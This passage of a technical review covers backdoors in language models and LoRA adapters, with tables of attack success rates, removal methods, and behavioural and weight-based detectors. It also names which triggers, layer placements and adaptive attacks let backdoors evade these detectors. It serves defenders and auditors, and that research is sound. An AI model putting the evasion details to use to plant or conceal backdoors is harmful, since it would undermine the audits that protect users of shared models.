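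The main test used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The original payload added a word before the answer to a sentiment question.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after Locphylax | Clean accuracy, before and after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

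Each figure is an average over word, sentence and paragraph triggers. The method was less effective against a syntactic trigger, which still had an ASR of 23% on Llama 3. Lin and colleagues installed their backdoors through full fine-tuning, human-feedback training and direct weight editing. They didn't test LoRA adapters, so the removal rates may not apply to them.

Before the second stage, Lin and colleagues plotted the model's vectors in two dimensions and found that inputs with the known and unknown triggers formed separate groups in the middle layers but came together in the last one. The last layer's vector almost directly determines the next token, and after the first stage the unknown trigger tends to produce the same fixed reply as the known ones. Similar replies would bring the vectors together there wherever the backdoor was, so the plot doesn't show that backdoors sit in the last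 layer. Lin and colleagues also attribute the grouping to the first stage overwriting the unknown trigger's answers.

Their attention tests point to earlier layers. In the Qwen model, they made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Before they added the known triggers, doing this to a head in layer 18 had the largest effect on the original backdoor, reducing ASR by about 40%. Afterwards, the largest effect was in layer 4, where ASR fell by about 94%. In a second model, the most important layers changed from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7.

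The added training had apparently moved the old backdoor onto the same attention heads that carry the new ones. This could explain why correcting the known triggers also corrects the unknown one, and it fits Iwahana and colleagues' finding that removal carries over between triggers that share a payload. It also means that further training can change which layer carries a backdoor, so a location measured in an adapter may be out of date after more fine-tuning.

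### How scoring can overstate a removal

An ASR that counts only the exact original payload can fall to zero while the trigger still controls the model's output. After the first stage of Locphylax, for example, a triggered question may produce the fixed reply instead of the original payload. By that measure the backdoor has been removed, although the user still gets a useless answer. The second stage should correct this, and Lin and colleagues print examples in which it does, but their main results give accuracy only for inputs without a trigger. Accuracy on triggered inputs would show how often the model answers normally again.

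Fu and Gao report both a looser and a stricter count for a few results, and the stricter one looks better each time. In one version of the retraining test, with a harmless adapter trained on only 100 examples, ASR after one epoch was 5.3% by the looser count and 0% by the stricter one. In another test, the counts were three of 12 requests (25.0%) and two of 12 (16.7%). These gaps are small, but in the first test the stricter count made a partial failure look like a complete success.

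Counting refusals has the opposite weakness. Lin and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, count a compliance attack as successful if the answer contains no recognisable refusal. Nonsense therefore counts as a success, as it probably did after early-layer steering. An answer that opens with a refusal and then complies would count as a failure, even though the backdoor worked.

Averaging over many triggers can hide a defence's failure. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the trained trigger still worked 100% of the time after the projection, but the average ASR over Fu and Gao's 20 suffixes was only 16.2%, compared with 17.5% before it. A reader who saw only the 16.2% figure might think the defence had left a minor problem.

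Fu and Gao also reproduced other removal methods on their 0.5B adapter. NEEDLE, which avoids removing directions that ordinary inputs use, left an ASR of 27.5% over the 20 suffixes, 33.5% in a larger test and 58.3% in the 12-request test before retraining. A method by Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim, which projects out one direction on both the input and output sides, reduced the ASR to 0%, but it returned to 97.2% after one epoch of poisoned training, and with Fu and Gao's version of LoRA-Patch it went from 0% to 100%. The LoRA-Patch result is weak evidence about the original method, because Fu and Gao edited the adapter's weights, whereas Huo and colleagues steer the running model and never reported an ASR of zero at their recommended setting.

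## How visible a backdoored adapter is to behavioural tests and weight analysis

Fu and Gao advise defenders to look for signs of a backdoor before removing anything. Whether they see any depends on what they measure. A backdoor can be stealthy because benign performance stays the same, because the payload rarely appears without the trigger, or because detectors miss it. An adapter can be stealthy in one of these ways but not another, as some of the classifiers in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* were. The table compares three of Lelle's adapters, and its last column gives the share of injections that the classifier missed when a random phrase preceded them instead of the trigger.

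| Base model | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Missed after random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Citation | 100% | 95.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Citation | 88–97% | 95.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Longer phrase | 90% | 95.7% | 1% |

All three adapters labelled 111 of the 116 ordinary test prompts correctly, so accuracy on those prompts can't distinguish them. The Llama adapter reacts to a lot of text besides its trigger, which makes it easy to detect by testing. The adapter with the longer trigger phrase reacts to almost nothing else, and one of Lelle's two behavioural statistics fails to detect it.

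### Probing with possible triggers

To test an adapter's behaviour, Lelle puts a series of prefixes before known injections and counts how often the classifier labels the result benign. The main set has 21 prefixes: the trigger, five similar citations, five citations of other authorities, five random phrases and five claims of authority. If r is the share of injections that get through with prefix p, and m is the number of prefixes, the two statistics are:

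$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

In one adapter with an ASR of 100%, the most effective of the 21 prefixes let every injection through and the average rate over all 21 was 0.30, so the gap between them was 0.70. In a clean adapter, the highest rate was 0.02 and the average was close to zero, so the gap was 0.02. A large gap indicates that a few prefixes work far better than the rest. A backdoor that reacted equally to all prefixes would have a gap of zero, so the mean is useful for detecting backdoors that react to many prefixes.

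Lelle tested the detector on four clean adapters and the 30 poisoned ones from the three-seed series. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns count the backdoored adapters that scored higher than every clean one.

| Prefixes used | AUC, gap | AUC, mean | Caught, gap | Caught, mean |
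|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger or similar citations | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Without any prefix similar to the trigger, the detector caught 83% to 87% of the backdoors. The adapters it missed all came from the lower half of the range of poisoned data, where ASR averaged 31% to 56%.

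Only four of the 34 adapters were clean, so the false positive rate is very uncertain. Lelle set the threshold from the highest clean score, so none of these four could be a false positive. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them. Lelle acknowledges that testing more clean adapters could raise the threshold and reduce the number of backdoors caught.

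A later experiment shows the problem. Lelle trained three more adapters with the longer trigger phrase, which consists mostly of common words, and tested them with a larger set of prefixes. These are the scores when no prefix resembled the trigger:

| Adapter | ASR | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Backdoored, seed 1 | 82% | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Backdoored, seed 2 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
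| Backdoored, seed 42 | 67% | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The clean adapter's gap is larger than those of two of the three backdoored adapters and above the earlier thresholds of 0.025 and 0.028, so the detector would have flagged it. The mean separates clean from backdoored adapters better, but the adapter with the highest ASR scores 0.008, at the threshold for that statistic. The most reliable of these backdoors was therefore the hardest to detect, probably because it reacted least to other text. When the prefixes included the trigger and close variants, all three backdoored adapters had gaps above 0.6.

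The original thresholds worked without adjustment on two other base models, although Lelle tested only one clean adapter for each. They flagged all six backdoored adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and all three for Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama, however, the backdoor responded to a different part of the same trigger, a common word at the start instead of the distinctive term. In the two adapters with strong backdoors, prefixes that began with that word let 84% to 90% of injections through, compared with 6% to 10% for other prefixes. Several of the test prefixes happened to begin with it, which helped the detector. Lelle can't explain why the backdoor responds to different words in the two model families, so an auditor can't predict which variations of a suspected trigger to try.

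Searching for effective prefixes avoids some of this guesswork. Lelle's simplified version of Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for inputs that change a model's answer, separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. An older method, STRIP, ranked every clean adapter of the six as more suspicious than every backdoored one. STRIP relies on a trigger keeping the model's answer fixed when other text is added, but here the clean classifiers had the steadier answers. Lelle describes these six adapters as an easy test because the backdoors were at full strength. However, the same amount of poisoned data gave an average ASR of only 31% in the main series, so the test may have been harder than Lelle suggests.

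### Statistics computed from the weights

An auditor can also examine an adapter without running it. Lelle measured the typical size of the entries in each module's update BA and calculated how much this size varied across the 196 modules of a 1.5B adapter. The variation was greater in all 30 backdoored adapters, including those the behavioural test had missed, than in any of the four clean ones. However, the lowest backdoored value was only 1% above the highest clean one.

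The same statistic had an AUC of 0.645 on the 7B model, with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached 0.697 and caught nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false positive. More clean adapters would not have restored the separation, because variation between random seeds hides the effect of the poisoning.

On Llama, the original statistic performed close to chance, but four others separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because an uninformative statistic has a 10% chance of perfectly separating two groups of three in one direction or the other, and Lelle lists results for ten statistics. A threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoors at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor would therefore need a set of clean adapters for each combination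 of base model and rank.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on several statistics at once. A rank-r update can be split into r pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value, σ. The classifier uses the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and two measures of how far one direction dominates:

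$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j, \quad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

E is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, and H is the entropy, which is high when the directions have similar strengths. For a rank-4 update with singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, E is 8 / 10 = 0.8 and H is 0.71. If all four were 2.5, E would be 0.25 and H would be 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored updates to look more like the first example, with one dominant direction, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs few directions. Their fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures whether a few entries of the update are unusually large.

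They compute these five numbers for the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Finding the singular values takes little compute because a small matrix can replace the full update, BA. The calculation factors B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The r × r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same nonzero singular values as BA. At rank 16, this matrix is 16 × 16, while the full update has thousands of rows and columns.

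For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. It then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without error. With only 50 of each kind, the true error rate for either could still be as high as about 6%.

The new adapters also closely resembled those used for training, with the same two kinds of trigger, the same range of poisoning, and ordinary tasks that all appeared in the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that the test covers coding and classification, but they list neither in its composition. They also don't report how often the backdoors worked or which ordinary tasks the backdoored adapters were trained on. If those tasks differed from the benign adapters' tasks, the classifier could have learned that difference. The result is good evidence that the classifier recognises new copies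 of a known attack, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise an attack absent from its training data.

The two studies differ on which statistics reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, the size of the updates was the best sign, and several measures of concentration were about as accurate as guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest sign in all three of their models. This is likely because Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, while the benign adapters in the other study covered eight datasets, so their updates would vary in size for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Shared adapters also cover many tasks, so size is probably less useful than concentration for screening them.

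### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to recover part of the trigger itself. The method takes the difference ΔW between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. For token k at layer l, the raw score is:

$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\rVert$$

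The sum runs over a group of matrices that are applied to the layer's input, either the query, key and value matrices or the gate and up matrices. The vector x is the token's representation when it reaches that layer. Khilar computes x by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run.

Raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same base model strengthens the response to many of the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ and standard deviation τ across pairs of clean models:

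$$z_l(k) = \frac{s_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{\tau_l(k)}$$

Suppose one token scores 9.0 and normally scores 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 3.0 but normally scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 5, which makes it the better candidate. The method takes each token's highest z across the layers it examines and returns the top token that is at least three letters long.

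In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, that token was part of the trigger phrase. The models came from two families and used six trigger phrases. Khilar chose the phrases after fixing the statistic. An auditor would still have to guess the rest of the phrase, but could start from one word instead of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a test on three other models, the method found the trigger in all three when it included a comparison with clean models, and in none when it didn't.

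The same score can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all, though this depends on the clean models used for comparison. It initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained differently from the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false positives and kept every detection. The trigger still ranked first in one model whose backdoor had stopped working, so a hit doesn't prove that the backdoor still works.

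Khilar did not test LoRA adapters or any model with more than half a billion parameters. The formula would apply directly to an adapter, with BA as ΔW. But a low-rank update has few input directions, and many tokens may overlap with them to a similar degree, which could make a trigger token harder to identify.

### Recognising triggered inputs while the model runs

A detector can also wait for an attacker to use the trigger. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, compare the internal vectors of each incoming text with those of known clean texts. Their method first measures how well each layer separates the task's ordinary classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and keeps the three best layers. In each of these it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

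$$D_i(x) = \sqrt{(f_i(x)-c_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i)}$$

Here f is the text's vector at layer i, c is the average clean vector, and Σ describes how clean vectors vary. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where clean vectors vary little. The method combines this distance with a score for unusual changes between successive layers.

Its average AUC was 98.13% over four attacks, four models and three datasets. Hu, Ding and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the layers. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.2 3B on a sentiment task:

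| Trigger | First half of layers | Last half | All layers | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 51.31% | 90.16% | 80.01% | 94.39% |
| Fixed sentence | 68.89% | 96.33% | 91.49% | 97.93% |
| Writing style | 97.83% | 98.94% | 98.50% | 99.44% |
| Sentence structure | 88.62% | 98.94% | 92.51% | 92.94% |

Using every layer was worse than using only the last half for all four triggers, so examining more layers does not necessarily improve detection. The selected layers did best for three of the triggers. For the sentence-structure trigger, the last half did six points better than the selected layers, although the 98.94% figure matches the one in the row above and could be a copying error.

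A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. For the rare-word trigger, the AUC was 94.39%, but the detector missed 32% of triggered inputs at the team's chosen threshold, which was meant to reject about 5% of clean inputs. Selecting layers by class also requires a task with classes, which a tool-calling or chat model may not have.

### Which layers and modules the detectors cover

An auditor who knows which layers and modules an adapter changes can check whether a given detector examines them. If the adapter is unmerged, the auditor can easily identify those layers and modules from its file, which contains separate matrices for each changed module in each layer.

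| Detector | Layers examined | Modules examined | Tests with confined backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, behaviour | Only the output | Only the output | None |
| Lelle, weights | All | All seven | None |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | One | Four attention matrices | Several depths, attention only |
| Khilar | Five of the first nine | Query, key, value, gate, up | Two depths |
| Hu, Ding and colleagues | Three, chosen from all | Layer output | None |

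A behavioural test should work wherever the backdoor is, since it depends only on outputs. The weight statistic would probably need new thresholds for attention-only and feed-forward-only adapters, which Lelle leaves to future work. It measures variation across modules, and an adapter with only some of the modules would have a different normal range.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested several layer depths and scored how well the two kinds of adapter separated, from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9, but 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. The score is relative to the other settings they tried, so 0.07 means one of the worst results in the set, not a complete failure. Their description suggests that each adapter changed only the layer under examination. If so, they never tested the detector on a backdoor outside the layer it examined. The detector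 also can't assess feed-forward modules, which carried the backdoor in several adapters that other researchers studied.

Late layers may have worked best because this detector mainly detects the payload. In one model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest output direction at layer 21 into a ranked list of tokens. The payload word had an average rank of about 5 for the most heavily poisoned adapters, but was missing from the top 20 for benign adapters and usually for the most lightly poisoned ones. Khilar's method searches for the trigger instead, which would explain why it works in early layers. This order, with the trigger in earlier layers than the payload, matches the order of the stages in the Gaperon models.

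Of these researchers, only Khilar tested a detector on backdoors that lie partly or wholly outside the layers it normally reads. When training left the first six layers unchanged, the detector still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models, because the layers it reads extend slightly past the sixth. When the first 13 layers were unchanged, it had to read the earliest changed layers instead, and it succeeded in 4 of 8 models.

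Attackers who prepared for the method were even more successful. One type of attack reduced trigger recovery to 0 of 16 models, although half of the models in one version of this attack lost their backdoor. Another type reduced recovery to 0 of 8, with an ASR of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy. In those eight models, the trigger token still ranked first at some individual layer, but not in the combined result. Reporting one candidate per layer would have found the token but also produced more false leads, and Khilar did not measure how many.

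### An attack with fewer false triggers

Probing works best on backdoors that react to more than their exact trigger, so a more selective backdoor should be harder to find. Chen, Sun and colleagues developed a more selective attack, Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack, and presented it at the security conference NDSS. They report that its false trigger rate on six LoRA models was 50% to 70% lower than that of earlier attacks, while its attack success rate remained high.

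The reduction in false triggers is relative, so its importance depends on the original rate. A rate of 20% would fall to between 6% and 10%, which users would still notice, while a rate of 2% would fall to 1% or less. Chen and colleagues also report better resistance to existing defences. According to a survey of the field, one weight-based detector caught none of the adapters. This result is second-hand and covers only one detector, but it is far below the perfect scores that detectors achieve on attacks like those in their training data.

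### What an auditor can conclude from a clean result

A clean behavioural result means that none of the tested prefixes activated a backdoor under the test conditions. It doesn't rule out other triggers, or a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is quantized, as in Liu and Yan's models. A clean weight result means that the adapter resembles the clean examples in the statistics and layers that the detector examined, which doesn't rule out a backdoor either.

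A clean result can still lower the probability of a backdoor. If 50 of 1,000 adapters have one, and the detector catches 83% of those and wrongly flags one clean adapter in five, a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 42 | 8 |
| Clean | 190 | 760 |

About 1% of the adapters that pass have a backdoor, compared with 5% before the test. Only 18% of the flagged adapters have one, so a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of a backdoor. If the attacker chose a trigger like Lelle's longer phrase and the auditor relied on the gap, an adapter that passed would be about as likely to have a backdoor as before the test, because the gap could not separate the adapters backdoored with that phrase from the clean one.

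Auditors rarely know which of these situations they are in, but they can test a detector on adapters like the one they are checking. They could train several clean adapters and several with harmless test backdoors that use varied triggers, all with the same base model, rank, layers and modules as the suspect adapter. A clean result for the suspect adapter means little if the detector misses many of the test backdoors. If it finds nearly all of them and rarely flags the clean adapters, a clean result is good evidence against similar backdoors, though not against one designed to evade that detector.
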